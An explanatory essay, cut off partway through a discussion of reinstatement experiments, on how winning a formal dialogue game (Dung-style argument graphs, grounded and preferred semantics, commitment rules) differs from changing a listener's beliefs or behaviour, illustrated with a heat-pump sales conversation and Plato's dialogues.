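# Winning a Formal Dialogue Game and Changing a Person's Beliefs: How They Differ, and What Follows for Systems That Argue with People

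## Four outcomes an argument can have

A formal dialogue game is a set of rules for an argument between two parties. The rules fix what each party may say at each turn, when the exchange ends, and who wins. Philosophers and computer scientists have designed such games since about 1970, first as models of fair argument and later as components of software. The rules do not cover what the loser believes afterwards or whether the loser acts differently. People sometimes change their minds because they lost an argument, but they also lose without changing their minds, and occasionally they adopt a position whose defender lost.

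An early case appears in Plato's *Gorgias*, where Socrates argues with Callicles, an Athenian who thinks the good life consists in using skill at public speaking to do whatever one sees fit. Blackson (2023) goes through the exchange in *Believing for Practical Reasons in Plato's Gorgias*. When Socrates reaches a conclusion that Callicles does not want to grant, Callicles refuses to continue, saying that he had been answering only for the sake of Gorgias, the teacher of rhetoric. Later he can point to no fault in the argument against him and tells Socrates that he somehow thinks Socrates is right, but adds, "I am not quite persuaded by you." (The Greek can also mean "not at all persuaded", though most translators prefer the milder version.) Kaiser (2017) asks about this in the title *Argumentativ überwunden, aber nicht überzeugt?* ("Overcome by arguments, but not convinced?").

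Terence Irwin, who translated the dialogue, suggests that Callicles remains unpersuaded because people may reasonably doubt an argument on first hearing and need to go over it several times before they trust it. Blackson thinks Callicles also resists because he enjoys believing that his own life is the good one, and would lose that pleasure if he accepted the refutation. Socrates expects that examining the same matters "often and in a better way" would persuade Callicles.

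Plato explores the suspicion of a hidden trick further in *Politeia* (the *Republic*). Adeimantus tells Socrates that listeners feel themselves led astray a little at each step because they have less practice at question and answer. They end up like weak draughts players with no piece left to move, in a game "of which words are the counters". Yet they still think they are right, because they can see that most people who stay with philosophy turn out strange or worse, and that the best of them become useless to their cities. Socrates agrees with this observation. So a person who has run out of replies may still have good evidence that never came up in the argument, and is not necessarily stubborn for remaining unconvinced.

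### Arguments about a heat pump

A duller case makes the parts easier to see. A salesperson wants a householder to replace a gas boiler. Three arguments come up:

- A: "Buy the heat pump, it will cut your bills."
- B: "Heat pumps fail in severe cold."
- C: "This model was tested at minus 25 degrees."

An argument here is a reason someone offers for a conclusion, even if part of it is unspoken. One argument attacks another when accepting the first gives a person grounds to reject the second. B attacks A because a pump that stops working in January will not save much. C attacks B and so defends A. The arguments and the attacks between them make up an argument graph, which in this case can be drawn as three points with one arrow from C to B and another from B to A.

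Nothing attacks C, so C stands and defeats B. B was the only attacker of A, so A stands too. These steps apply what logicians call a semantics, a general rule that determines which arguments in a graph a person may accept together. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced these graphs in 1995. They are convenient because they leave out what the arguments are about, so someone who knows nothing about heating can still work out that A stands.

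Two further arguments can change the result:

- D: "The test used a new, well-insulated house."
- E: "I am moving out next year."

D attacks C. If the householder says D, C is defeated, so B stands again and defeats A. E attacks A directly. If the householder says E but not D, C still defeats B, but nothing attacks E, so A is defeated even if the pump runs well at minus 25.

D and E also work differently. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006), a review of the main rule systems, uses John Pollock's distinction between rebutting and undercutting arguments. A rebutting argument supports the opposite conclusion, while an undercutting argument challenges only whether the stated reason supports the conclusion in the circumstances. D is an undercutting argument, because the test took place but provides little evidence about a draughty old house. E is closer to a rebuttal, since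 it is a reason not to buy, but it doesn't challenge the prediction that the pump will cut the bills of whoever lives there. A combines that prediction with advice, and the householder can accept the prediction while rejecting the advice.

The whole conversation is a persuasion dialogue, a rule-governed exchange that starts from a difference of opinion and aims to resolve it. The salesperson is the proponent, who defends the claim, and the householder is the opponent, who doubts it but, in Prakken's definition, need not assert the contrary. Persuasion dialogues differ formally from other types in their result. Their outcome rules determine a winner and a loser, whereas a negotiation ends in a division of resources and a deliberation ends in a decision.

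### Where the outcomes come apart

A formal win is a victory under those outcome rules. If the householder says B, hears C, and has nothing to add, the salesperson has won under rules that follow the graph.

Judged persuasiveness is how persuasive observers say an argument or a speaker is. If friends are listening at the kitchen table, a neighbour might take the householder's side and tell a long, funny story about a cousin whose pump iced up over Christmas. In the graph, the story only repeats B, which C has already countered, so the salesperson still has the formal win. But the friends may well say that the neighbour made the better case. Some exchanges are held mainly to win over observers. In *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, Walton (1993) says that each side's real goal in a debate is to persuade a third party, usually an audience or a referee, and that the arguments that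 do this need not be very rational.

Belief change is the difference an exchange makes to what the listener believes. High marks from observers are weak evidence of it. If the friends all own heat pumps already, they may call the salesperson superb without changing their own beliefs, because they were already convinced. The householder can say "that is the best case I have heard" and still expect the same bills as before. A judge can even call a case unanswerable without believing it. David Hume did this with George Berkeley's arguments, which he read as sceptical. Burnham (2006), replying to a reader's question about the remark, quotes it from the *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*: the arguments "admit of no answer and produce no conviction". Burnham points out that conviction here is a psychological matter. Hume thought scepticism was rationally possible but psychologically impossible.

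The householder might have come to think better of heat pumps that week anyway, after opening a gas bill. To tell what difference the conversation made, we need some idea of what the householder would have believed without it. In practice, that means comparing people who had the conversation with similar people who did not.

Another outcome is a change in behaviour, which may not follow a change in belief. The householder may sincerely come to believe that the pump would cut the bills and still not buy one. Given E, this is sensible, because the savings would go to the next occupant. Other cases are harder to explain. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes Kaipeng, whom the Stoics have persuaded that death is not bad. Kaipeng can recite the arguments and fully accepts them while making them. But he trembles on the battlefield, and not only at the thought of pain,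 and he takes steps to put off his own death that duty does not explain. One may doubt whether Kaipeng fully believes the Stoic view. That doubt is a good reason to record what people say they believe separately from what they do, instead of inferring one from the other.

A listener can reach a later outcome without the earlier ones. The householder might sign the contract only to get the salesperson out of the kitchen, which is a change in behaviour with no change in belief. Or the householder might beat the salesperson with D, later decide that really cold nights are rare where they live, and come to believe A even though the salesperson lost the argument.

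### From Aristotle to dialogue games

Aristotle was the first to treat the distinction systematically, making dialectic and rhetoric separate skills. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002), the dialectician tests whether a set of claims is consistent, working by question and answer and needing the opponent's explicit assent to each premise. The orator tries to persuade a particular audience, mostly in continuous speech, and builds on what that audience already believes. Plato's *Gorgias* had sharply opposed the two skills, but Aristotle called them counterparts and thought that people are most easily persuaded when they suppose that something has been proven.

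Aristotle defined rhetoric as the ability to see what might persuade in a given case, and he did not make success part of the definition. A good orator can fail to move an audience that is too partisan or stubborn, just as a good physician can neglect nothing that might heal and still lose patients. Besides argument, Aristotle counted the speaker's character and the listener's emotional state as means of persuasion. An argument graph represents neither, so it leaves out much of what persuades people.

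Medieval logicians practised rule-bound disputations known as obligations, but the tradition lapsed. Prakken suggests that its modern revival probably began with two publications by the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin, in 1970 and 1971. Hamblin's book *Fallacies* (1970) set out to explain what is wrong with arguments such as begging the question, which logic alone could not explain well. Hamblin proposed looking at the conversation in which the argument occurs and treating a fallacy as a breach of its rules. He studied such conversations as dialectical systems. *Wittgenstein’s Influence On Hamblin’s Concept Of ‘Dialectical’* (2010) quotes his description of a dialectical system as "a regulated dialogue or family of dialogues". Its rules determine what a speaker may say next, and a running record tracks each speaker's commitments, the statements they have publicly taken on.

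This move changed the standard for a good argument. According to notes on the book from McMaster University, Hamblin first asks whether the premises are true, then whether the arguers know them to be true, and finally whether the arguers accept them. He still held that no argument ever settles a dispute once and for all. Walton notes that Hamblin's own game was meant to exchange information and had no explicit rules for winning and losing, so a player could answer "no commitment" to every question indefinitely. Walton's games of the 1980s fixed this partly by requiring each player to prove a thesis, using the other side's commitments as premises, in order to win.

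Walton also introduced the term "persuasion dialogue" in 1984, and in 1995 he and Erik Krabbe published the classification of dialogues that most later work follows. *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) reproduces it. Besides persuasion, the classification covers negotiation, inquiry, deliberation, information seeking and eristic exchanges such as quarrels. For each type, it lists the goal of the dialogue separately from the participants' aims. The goal of a persuasion dialogue is to resolve a conflict between points of view, and each participant aims to persuade the other. Influencing onlookers is listed only as a side benefit of persuasion dialogue, whereas participants in an eristic exchange aim partly to win in the eyes of onlookers. Real conversations tend to mix types. The heat-pump conversation is a persuasion dialogue about bills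 and cold weather within the householder's larger deliberation about what to do with the boiler.

### When software joins the argument

For most of this history, the difference between winning a formal dialogue and changing someone's mind had little practical importance. That began to change in the early 1990s, when, according to Prakken, several branches of computer science took up persuasion dialogues. Researchers used them in models of legal procedure, tutoring programs, and multi-agent systems, where independent programs have to work together or bargain.

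In some of these settings, a formal win is enough. If both parties are programs, the designer can make each one act on whatever it has conceded. A court's ruling takes effect whether or not the losing side agrees with it. But no designer can write a rule that makes a person act on a lost argument, so a tutoring program can win an argument with a student under the rules, and the student can still go into the exam with the same misconception.

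The difficulty grows with an automated persuasion system, which is software that holds a dialogue with a person to change what they believe or do. Someone has to decide what counts as success for it, and the possible measures take very different amounts of work to check. The program can compute a formal win from the transcript by itself as soon as the conversation ends. Judged persuasiveness requires people to read the transcript and rate it. To measure belief change, researchers have to question listeners before and after and find a comparison group. To measure behaviour, they have to wait, perhaps until the next winter, and see who bought a heat pump. Evaluators may be tempted to measure an outcome that is easy to check and report it as one that is harder to check.

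Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) note in *Change My View* that what ought to persuade a fully rational agent may fail in practice, and that what works need not involve the best evidence. Large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce more of it, make this an everyday problem because they can argue about heat pumps with anybody, in ordinary language, with no argument graph and no agreed rules for winning. A developer cannot tell whether such a model has persuaded a householder by checking who had the last word, since the householder may have let C pass without comment because they were already about to move house.

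## How a dialogue game decides the winner, and why a concession is not a belief

Most people need no theory to see who is ahead when there are only three arguments. It is harder with thirty, and when arguments attack each other in circles, sensible people disagree. A semantics is a rule for deciding the outcome, and it has to cover every possible graph of arguments and attacks. Logicians have proposed several semantics, and a speaker can win under one and lose under another.

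### Which arguments can stand together

In *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, Caminada restates Dung's definitions roughly as follows. A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks itself or another member. A set *defends* an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. A person who holds an admissible set can therefore answer every objection to it in the graph using only arguments in the set.

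In the graph with A ("it will cut your bills"), B ("heat pumps fail in severe cold") and C ("this model was tested at minus 25 degrees"), the set {A, B} is not conflict-free, because B attacks A. The set {A} is conflict-free but not admissible, because nothing in it attacks B. The set {A, C} is admissible, because C attacks B. The set {C} and the empty set are also admissible, the latter because it contains no arguments to defend. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains, so {A, C} is the only one here.

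The *grounded extension* comes from a calculation that starts with nothing and keeps adding whatever the current set defends:

- The empty set defends only arguments that have no attackers. In this graph that means C.
- {C} defends C and also A, because B is A's only attacker and C attacks B.
- {A, C} defends A and C and nothing further, so the calculation stops.

The grounded extension is therefore {A, C}. Adding D (the well-insulated test house) changes it to {B, D}, and adding E (the move next year) instead of D changes it to {C, E}.

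In the games below, an argument is labeled *in* if the person accepts it, *out* if an accepted argument attacks it, and *undecided* otherwise.

The preferred and grounded extensions of the heat-pump graph are the same because the graph has no loops, which are chains of attacks that lead back to where they began. Caminada, Dvořák and Vesic point out in *Preferred Semantics as Socratic Discussion* that the standard semantics all agree on such graphs. They can disagree when there is a loop. Suppose the salesperson says of the neighbour's pump, "It ran all through January, the installer told me" (F), and the householder replies, "It was broken for half of January, their son told me" (G). F and G form a loop because each is a reason to reject the other, and nobody at the table knows anything more.

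F attacks its only attacker, so {F} is admissible. {G} is admissible for the same reason, and both sets are preferred extensions. The grounded extension is empty, because every argument has an attacker and the empty set defends nothing. So a salesperson who defends F wins if F only has to belong to some admissible set, and loses if F has to belong to the grounded extension. The result depends on which rule is used, even though the householder has heard the same two sentences and believes the same things about the neighbour's pump in both cases.

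Caminada describes the difference as between arguments a person *can* accept and arguments a person *has to* accept. An argument belongs to a preferred extension if at least one reasonable position accepts it, and to the grounded extension if all of them do. One reasonable position on the neighbour's pump accepts F, another accepts G, and a third leaves both undecided.

### The grounded game

Caminada and Podlaszewski, in *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue*, turned the grounded calculation into a conversation with four kinds of move:

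- *claim*: the proponent opens the game by claiming that the main argument is in.
- *why*: the opponent asks for a reason for one label.
- *because*: the proponent gives the reason. An argument is in because all its attackers are out. An argument is out because at least one of its attackers is in.
- *concede*: the opponent agrees to a label.

Each player has a record of commitments. The proponent adds every claim and reason they state to their record, while the opponent adds only what they concede. The proponent may not reuse an earlier statement as a reason unless the opponent has conceded it. When no legal move remains, the proponent wins if the opponent has conceded the main claim. Otherwise the opponent wins.

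On the graph with A, B and C the whole game takes eight moves.

| Step | Move | Proponent's record | Opponent's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | claim: A is in | A in | empty |
| 2 | why is A in? | A in | empty |
| 3 | because B is out | A in, B out | empty |
| 4 | why is B out? | A in, B out | empty |
| 5 | because C is in | A in, B out, C in | empty |
| 6 | concede: C is in | A in, B out, C in | C in |
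| 7 | concede: B is out | A in, B out, C in | C in, B out |
| 8 | concede: A is in | A in, B out, C in | C in, B out, A in |

The turning point is step 6. Nothing attacks C, so the opponent has nothing to ask about and must concede. The other concessions then follow in reverse order.

If the graph includes D, the opponent can ask why C is in. The proponent has to answer that D is out, but can't say why, because nothing attacks D. If the graph includes E instead, the proponent has to declare both B and E out at step 3, but can justify only B being out. In the example of the neighbour's pump, the proponent says that F is in because G is out. The only reason for G being out is that F is in, which is still in dispute, so the rules forbid the proponent from using that reason and the proponent loses.

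In an older version, the Standard Grounded Game, the players took turns attacking each other's last argument until one of them could not move. The salesperson could win a round against a householder who raised only B, even though E was also in the graph. Winning one round therefore proved little, and to establish A the proponent needed a plan that covered every possible reply. Caminada and Podlaszewski objected that seeing one attacker dealt with can hardly lead a person to accept that all the attackers are out. Their version therefore handles all the objections in one conversation, as people normally do when they try to persuade each other.

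The paper's main theorem is that, in any finite graph, the proponent wins at least one possible discussion of an argument exactly when that argument is in the grounded extension. A win implies that the argument is in the extension because of the order in which the opponent makes concessions. The opponent concedes that an argument is "in" only after conceding that all its attackers are "out", and concedes that an argument is "out" only after conceding that one of its attackers is "in". The first concession must therefore concern an argument with no attackers, and each later concession repeats a step of the grounded calculation.

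In the other direction, the theorem guarantees only that some winnable discussion exists. Suppose A has two attackers, B and C, and B also attacks the argument that the proponent needs against C. If the opponent asks about B and C in an unlucky order, the proponent has to rely on a label that is still in dispute, and loses a claim that the graph supports.

Caminada describes a later game that avoids this problem. The proponent says that an argument "has to be the case", the opponent replies that an attacker "can be the case", and the opponent later concedes the proponent's claims and retracts its own. The heat-pump game then takes six moves: A has to be, B can be, C has to be, concede C, retract B, concede A. Under these rules the proponent can always win with an argument from the grounded extension. The proponent need only reply each time with the counterattack that the grounded calculation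 would reach earliest, because the discussion then never loops.

### An opponent with no choice

Caminada and Podlaszewski call the opponent "maximally sceptical", meaning that the opponent concedes only when it can't avoid doing so. At that point it must concede, because the rules make a *why* move illegal whenever a *concede* move is available. The opponent's only choice is which label to question next.

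A real householder has many more moves than the game allows. They can say "let me sleep on it", or ask whether the salesperson gets a commission. Callicles could find no fault in the argument but still was not quite persuaded, and the game has no move for saying so. These limits also made a theorem possible, because whether the opponent concedes depends only on the graph and on earlier concessions. Step 6 would come out the same if the opponent were a heating engineer or a short computer program.

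So the win is a fact about the graph. The same result would hold with a person only if that person behaved like this opponent, which would need separate evidence.

### The Socratic game

The game for preferred semantics is about whether somebody can hold a position. Caminada and colleagues name its players M and S, after Menexenus and Socrates in one of Plato's dialogues. M claims to have a reasonable position in which some argument is accepted. S picks an argument that attacks anything M has accepted so far, points out that M must reject this attacker, and asks on what grounds. M answers with an argument against the attacker. S may not repeat a question, though M may reuse an answer. S wins if M contradicts themselves or cannot answer a question, and M wins if S runs out of questions.

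In the example of the neighbour's pump, M accepts F, and S asks on what grounds M rejects G. M answers "F", which is now legal. S has nothing left to ask, so M wins with the claim that lost the grounded game.

M cannot win with every argument. Suppose A attacks B, B attacks C, and C attacks A. If M defends A, M can explain why C is out only by accepting B. But A attacks B, so S can reply that M must now reject A, the argument M set out to defend.

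S makes no commitments in this game, and every statement about what is in or out counts as M's commitment. When M wins, S has not conceded the claim, even for the sake of argument. A salesperson playing M could beat a householder who agrees with nothing, and the win would show only that the salesperson's position is coherent.

A win for S is no better a guide to what M will believe afterwards. It shows that M's statements are inconsistent, but it doesn't determine which of them M will give up. Caminada and colleagues quote Plato's *Sophist*, which says that people refuted in this way grow angry with themselves, gentle towards others, and free of "great prejudices and harsh notions". That is a prediction about people, and Plato's own character Callicles is a counterexample to it.

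### Outcome rules

Games differ in what counts as winning, but Prakken lists conditions that any persuasion game should meet. No player both wins and loses, and there is a winner only if there is a loser. The winner must also have kept their point of view, so a winning proponent is still committed to the claim at the end, and a winning opponent is still not committed to it. With two players, one side's gain is therefore the other's loss, and a householder who learns something useful about heat pumps and says so has lost.

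Within these limits, Prakken distinguishes two kinds of system. In *pure persuasion*, the players' points of view and commitments alone determine the outcome. The proponent wins if and only if everyone on both sides ends up committed to the claim, and the opponent wins if and only if nobody does. If only some players are committed to it, there is no winner. One of Walton and Krabbe's systems ends after a fixed number of turns, and the players can easily reach that point with their commitments unchanged and the dispute unresolved.

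All other systems are for *conflict resolution*, in which a player can lose while still standing by their view. The usual example is a trial, where a court can convict a suspect who maintains their innocence throughout, because the rules give the decision to a third party. Similarly, the householder and the salesperson could agree to let the householder's sister, a heating engineer, decide who is right. If she decided for the salesperson, the householder would lose without conceding anything.

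Stalling can also decide a game. Prakken's own system determines a current winner after every move, based on whether the opening claim has survived the replies so far. An opponent can put off defeat by challenging one premise after another. As a remedy, Prakken mentions a referee who can shift the burden of proof, so that the challenger has to give reasons for doubting. Without a referee, a player may give up only because they have run out of time.

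### What goes on the record

In both kinds of system, the rules work on commitments. Prakken's general definition allows players to have beliefs, even contradictory ones, but does not require their commitments to match those beliefs. For example, an accused person can defend their innocence in court while knowing that they are guilty.

Systems differ greatly in how a claim gets onto a player's record, and some of their rules have very little to do with belief. In Jim Mackenzie's 1979 system, silence implies consent. When one player claims something, it also goes on the listener's record and stays there until the listener challenges it. A householder who wasn't listening would still be committed to what the salesperson claimed about the heat pump.

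Walton and Krabbe distinguish *assertions* from *concessions*. Players must defend their assertions if the other side challenges them, but need not defend their concessions. Conceding a point can therefore mean only agreeing not to dispute it for now. Walton and Krabbe also allow for *dark-side commitments*, which players bring into the conversation, often without being aware of them. These look more like beliefs than assertions or concessions do, but Prakken leaves them out of the formal treatment because they are so hard to model.

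In *Strategic Argumentation in Rigorous Persuasion Dialogue*, Devereux and Reed describe one of Walton and Krabbe's games in which the opponent can never withdraw a concession. If the opponent challenges something they conceded earlier, the proponent may announce "You said so yourself!" and win immediately. This is a reasonable way to penalise inconsistency, but a person can be inconsistent because they conceded too quickly, and in that case the challenge is a better guide to what they think than the concession.

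Dialogue games track commitments rather than beliefs because the referee and the players can read a record of commitments without guessing at anyone's thoughts. Each player can also build arguments from what the other has granted. If beliefs counted, a player could escape any objection by saying they had never believed the point.

*A dialogue model of belief* treats a belief as a stable proposition that one party infers from the other's commitments, including those shown by the other's actions and goals. The inference is abductive, meaning that the party looks for the best explanation of the evidence. Suppose the householder says "yes, it would cut my bills" and then orders a new gas boiler. If they are staying in the house and can afford the pump, the best explanation may be that they did not mean what they said, but if they are moving out, it may be that they did. The transcript is the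 same in both cases, so the inference needs evidence from outside the game.

### Rules that look inside the players

A designer can also write rules that link an agent's moves to its beliefs. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud did this in *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues* for software agents, which are programs that act and bargain on their own. They gave each agent an attitude, which links the arguments it can build to the moves it may make. Prakken lists three attitudes for asserting and three for accepting.

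| What the agent must be able to build | Attitude to asserting | Attitude to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| an argument for the claim | confident | credulous |
| an argument for the claim, and no stronger counterargument | careful | cautious |
| an argument that belongs to the grounded extension of everything the agent has to reason with | thoughtful | sceptical |

The agents reason from their own beliefs together with whatever the other side has stated in the dialogue. Prakken uses small examples to show that this has odd effects. Suppose one agent believes p and the other believes nothing. When the first agent claims p, the second has to concede immediately, even if its attitude is sceptical, because the claim is now part of what it reasons from and it has no beliefs that count against p.

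A stubborn player can also prevent agreement on a better-supported claim. Suppose the salesperson believes that the pump passed a test in the cold and that a pump which passes such a test will cope with the winter. The householder believes only that it won't cope, and the salesperson's two beliefs count as stronger. When the salesperson claims that the pump will cope, a cautious householder has to reply that it won't. Under the rules, the salesperson must then ask why, and the householder offers the same belief again as its own support. Since no player may repeat a move, the conversation ends there without agreement. Together, the two players' beliefs support the salesperson's claim, but the salesperson never got to mention the test.

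The main benefit of these rules is that they make it possible to prove things about the dialogues. Prakken reports that Parsons and Peter McBurney proved, for one set of rules, that if both agents end up committed to a claim, their pooled beliefs support it. Agreement under those rules is therefore good evidence about what the agents jointly know. Under another set of rules, this provably fails in some cases, so the guarantee depends on the details of the protocol. The outcome can also depend on the agents' tactics, and *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues*, by Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, investigates how far it does.

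Prakken says that a protocol has a *public semantics* if whether a move is legal never depends on what the players believe. A rule such as "concede only if you can build an acceptable argument for the claim" lacks this property, because a referee would have to inspect a player's beliefs to find out whether a concession was legal. The designer of a software agent may be able to do that, but nobody can do it with a person. A referee therefore can't require people to concede sincerely, and a concession can follow every enforceable rule and still be insincere. For this reason, some theorists keep attitudes out of the protocol and treat them as part of how an individual player plays.

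Devereux and Reed make the link even closer. They give each agent an argument graph as its memory and define its beliefs as the grounded extension of that graph. Persuading such an agent means adding arguments to its graph until the grounded extension changes. They assume the opponent is "honest and open-minded", so any argument that enters the graph has its full effect.

Even then, a good argument can backfire. In one of their examples, the opponent has an objection to the proponent's claim. The proponent knows two arguments that would defeat the objection and picks one. The opponent grants it but has a counterargument, which the proponent also defeats. But in the opponent's graph, the argument the proponent has just defended also attacks the proponent's own claim, and the counterargument had kept that attack from succeeding. The proponent gives up, although the other argument would have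 won.

Something similar could easily happen in the kitchen. The householder worries about cold nights, and instead of mentioning the test, the salesperson says the pump has an electric backup heater. That answers the worry but also gives the householder a new reason to doubt that the pump will cut the bills.

### Convincing as the aim of arguing

Convincing is central to pragma-dialectics, a theory that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst set out in 1984 and that Popa (2024) reassesses in *Convincing in Pragma-Dialectics*. The theory treats arguing as a speech act, something a person does by speaking, and convincing as its associated effect. A speaker argues correctly only if they believe that the listener does not yet accept the claim, will accept the premises, and will accept the premises as a justification of the claim. The speaker must also find the claim and the premises acceptable.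 A change in the listener's commitments counts as convincing only if it comes from rational consideration of the argument, not from seduction or violence.

In the theory's ideal discussion, the parties discover their disagreement, agree on starting points, argue, and then draw a conclusion. They have *resolved* the disagreement if they reach a joint conclusion by exchanging arguments, but only *settled* it if they take a vote or go to a judge. So a pragma-dialectician would deny that a trial resolves a difference of opinion, although trials are the standard example of what Prakken calls conflict resolution.

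This seems much closer to a change of mind than a formal win does, but Popa finds that the theory still doesn't explain how the change happens. It counts convincing as successful if the listener now accepts the claim, the premises, and the premises as a justification for the claim. The argument doesn't have to be the cause. If the householder opens a shocking gas bill while the salesperson is talking, and the bill is what changes their mind, all the conditions may still hold.

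Popa also shows that "accept" changes its meaning from one condition to the next. It can mean already having a proposition among one's commitments, the way one has a conviction. It can mean adding a proposition on the spot, which a listener may do because the speaker is charming or seems to know the subject. It can also mean recognising that some statements are meant as a justification. A concession in a dialogue game is acceptance in the second sense, and it doesn't establish whether the householder has the conviction afterwards. A theory that uses one word for both adding a proposition and having a conviction will tend to hide the difference.

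Popa also raises a dilemma taken from Erik Krabbe. If the listener must accept the premises before the argument begins, the argument seems only to remind them of what they already thought. If the listener need not accept them, the speaker is relying on premises the listener does not share, which is close to begging the question. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst let the parties deal with contested premises by checking their list of agreed points, consulting a reference work or making observations together. Popa replies that checking and observing are not acts of arguing, so something other than argument convinces the listener at the decisive moment.

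Popa concludes from this that evidence, rather than argument, convinces people. Suppose Mary and John disagree about whether a party is a success. They find out that both would call it a success if at least ten guests had come, so they go round the house counting. When John sees the tenth guest, he changes his mind, whether or not Mary says anything. On this account, argument is for finding out whether a disagreement is real and what would decide it.

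Argument does seem to convince people sometimes. A person can accept every premise of an argument for years without putting them together, as anyone who has been surprised by a proof knows. The householder may have known about the test and worried about the winter without connecting the two. The party example also works only because John sincerely holds the ten-guest standard. If he agreed to it just to keep Mary company, he will see the tenth guest and still think the party is dull. But the example is still useful to the salesperson. The householder has only the salesperson's word for C, so seeing the test certificate or a neighbour's meter might be more convincing than another round of replies.

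### From a formal win to a belief

Suppose the salesperson wins the grounded game with A, B and C. We need at least four further assumptions to conclude that the householder now believes A.

1. *The concession is sincere.* The householder says "you're right" because they think so, and not to get the salesperson out of the kitchen. They also have to go on thinking so after the salesperson has driven off.
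2. *The householder's standard of acceptance is the game's standard.* Given two conflicting stories about the neighbour's pump, one person will pick a story and another will suspend judgement. A person may also fail to return to A once C has defeated B, and psychologists have run experiments on exactly this kind of reinstatement.
3. *All the relevant arguments are on the table.* The theorem about the grounded game covers the graph that the players use, and no other. A householder who keeps E to themselves loses the game and still has a perfectly good reason not to follow the advice.
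4. *The householder sees the attacks as attacks.* The game takes it for granted that C defeats B. The householder may hear "tested at minus 25 degrees" as advertising and give it no weight. They may even wonder why anyone tested the pump in the cold if there was never a problem. The backup heater is an example of the opposite mistake, where the listener sees an attack that the speaker did not know was there.

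If all four conditions hold, we can infer from the win that the householder believes A, because their own graph matches the game's graph, their own standard selects A, and they say what they concluded. If any condition fails, the householder may still believe A, but the win is no longer a reason to think so.

A designer of these games could fairly reply that none of this is a criticism, because the games were never meant to predict what people will think. Caminada and Podlaszewski contrast classical logic, which rests on the notion of truth, with formal argumentation, in which one infers "what can be defended in rational discussion". A householder who hears C and is not persuaded therefore does not refute grounded semantics.

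This seems right as a defence of the definitions, but it doesn't cover every use people have in mind for the games. Caminada suggests that a medical program could use them to explain its advice. The program recommends a medicine, the doctor objects that the patient is diabetic and could suffer side effects, and the program answers that recent studies found these to be minor. Caminada writes that if the doctor finds the discussion natural, this will "hopefully" increase the doctor's confidence in the program's answer. Testing that prediction would require asking doctors.

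## Whether people accept the arguments that the rules accept

A formal win is evidence of belief only if the listener judges arguments by the same standard as the game. Researchers can check this fairly directly by showing people a few arguments, asking how strongly they believe the conclusion, and comparing the answers with each argument's status under a semantics. Very few did so before about 2009. Logicians usually defended a semantics with an example about a bird that may or may not fly, or with a general principle that seemed right to them, so their evidence was their own intuition.

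### How far a defended argument recovers

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested reinstatement, the return of an attacked argument to acceptance once something defeats its attacker. They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai and gave each of them 18 short problems. One set went roughly like this:

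- A: "The battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt."
- B: "The car got a new battery today, so the battery is working."
- C: "The garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery."

As in the heat-pump case, C attacks B and B attacks A. Participants saw A alone, then A with B, then all three. Each time, they rated A's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). Across six such sets, the average rating was 5.9 for A alone, 4.0 after B was added, and 5.2 after C was added.

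Under all the standard semantics, A has the same status at the end as at the start, but participants restored only 1.2 of the 1.9 points they had taken away from it. The remaining gap was statistically significant. Rahwan and colleagues point out that the opposite result would also have made sense, since seeing an objection fail might have made people more confident in A than they were at first. They conclude that a program arguing with people may do better not to raise an objection, even one it can answer. For example, a salesperson offering a heat pump should perhaps not mention cold weather unless the householder does.

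The ratings conflict with the theory less than they seem to. The middle of the scale, 4, means "as false as true". If accepting a conclusion means thinking it more likely true than false, then the average rating went from acceptance to indecision and back to acceptance, which is close to what reinstatement requires. C was also a fairly weak answer to B. Another 18 people rated B's conclusion at 5.1 when they saw B alone and at 4.1 when they saw it with C, so C left them undecided about B, whereas under the theory they would reject it. Someone undecided about whether Alex has a new battery has good reason to be less sure than before that the car will halt.

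### Two defenders who contradict each other

In a second study, Rahwan and colleagues gave 47 people either the same pattern or a harder one, *floating reinstatement*. In one of the harder problems, argument A is that Cody does not fly and so cannot escape by flying. B is that Cody is a bird and so flies. C is that Cody is a rabbit and so not a bird, and D is that Cody is a cat and so not a bird. C and D both attack B, and they attack each other because Cody cannot be both a rabbit and a cat.

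Grounded and preferred semantics treat A differently here. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. The two preferred extensions, {A, C} and {A, D}, both contain A.

The ratings of A fell and recovered in the same way in both groups. People found the floating problems slightly harder to understand (4.0 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale). Neither this difficulty nor a preference for C over D made a detectable difference to their ratings of A. Rahwan and colleagues concluded that the result supports preferred semantics over grounded semantics.

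That conclusion rests on not finding a difference between two groups of about two dozen people, which is weaker evidence than finding one. The Cody example is also a favorable case for floating reinstatement, because neither rabbits nor cats are birds, so people don't need to decide which Cody is. If C and D were two witnesses with incompatible stories, the contradiction would be a reason to distrust both. The philosopher John Horty, whom Rahwan and colleagues quote, had tried an example in which a conclusion rests on two conflicting pieces of evidence, and most of the people who heard it were suspicious.

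### Explaining the incomplete recovery

Rahwan and colleagues suggested that people in reasoning experiments suspend their disbelief. They can think of many objections to a statement about Alex's battery but keep them to themselves, because the experimenter seems to want them to accept the statement. Once the experimenter raises an objection, they feel free to use their own.

Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen tested this online in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments* (2021). They ran three experiments, each starting with 130 volunteers, 20 to 34 of whom dropped out before the end. They reused the six Dubai argument sets and added two of their own.

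The first experiment repeated the Dubai procedure and got the same pattern. The average rating of A was 5.61 before the attack and 5.21 after the defence.

In the second experiment, participants saw A, B and C together and gave a single rating. If a newly raised objection breaks the suspension of disbelief, confidence should have stayed high, because no objection was added later. The average rating was 5.12, about the same as after the defence in the first experiment.

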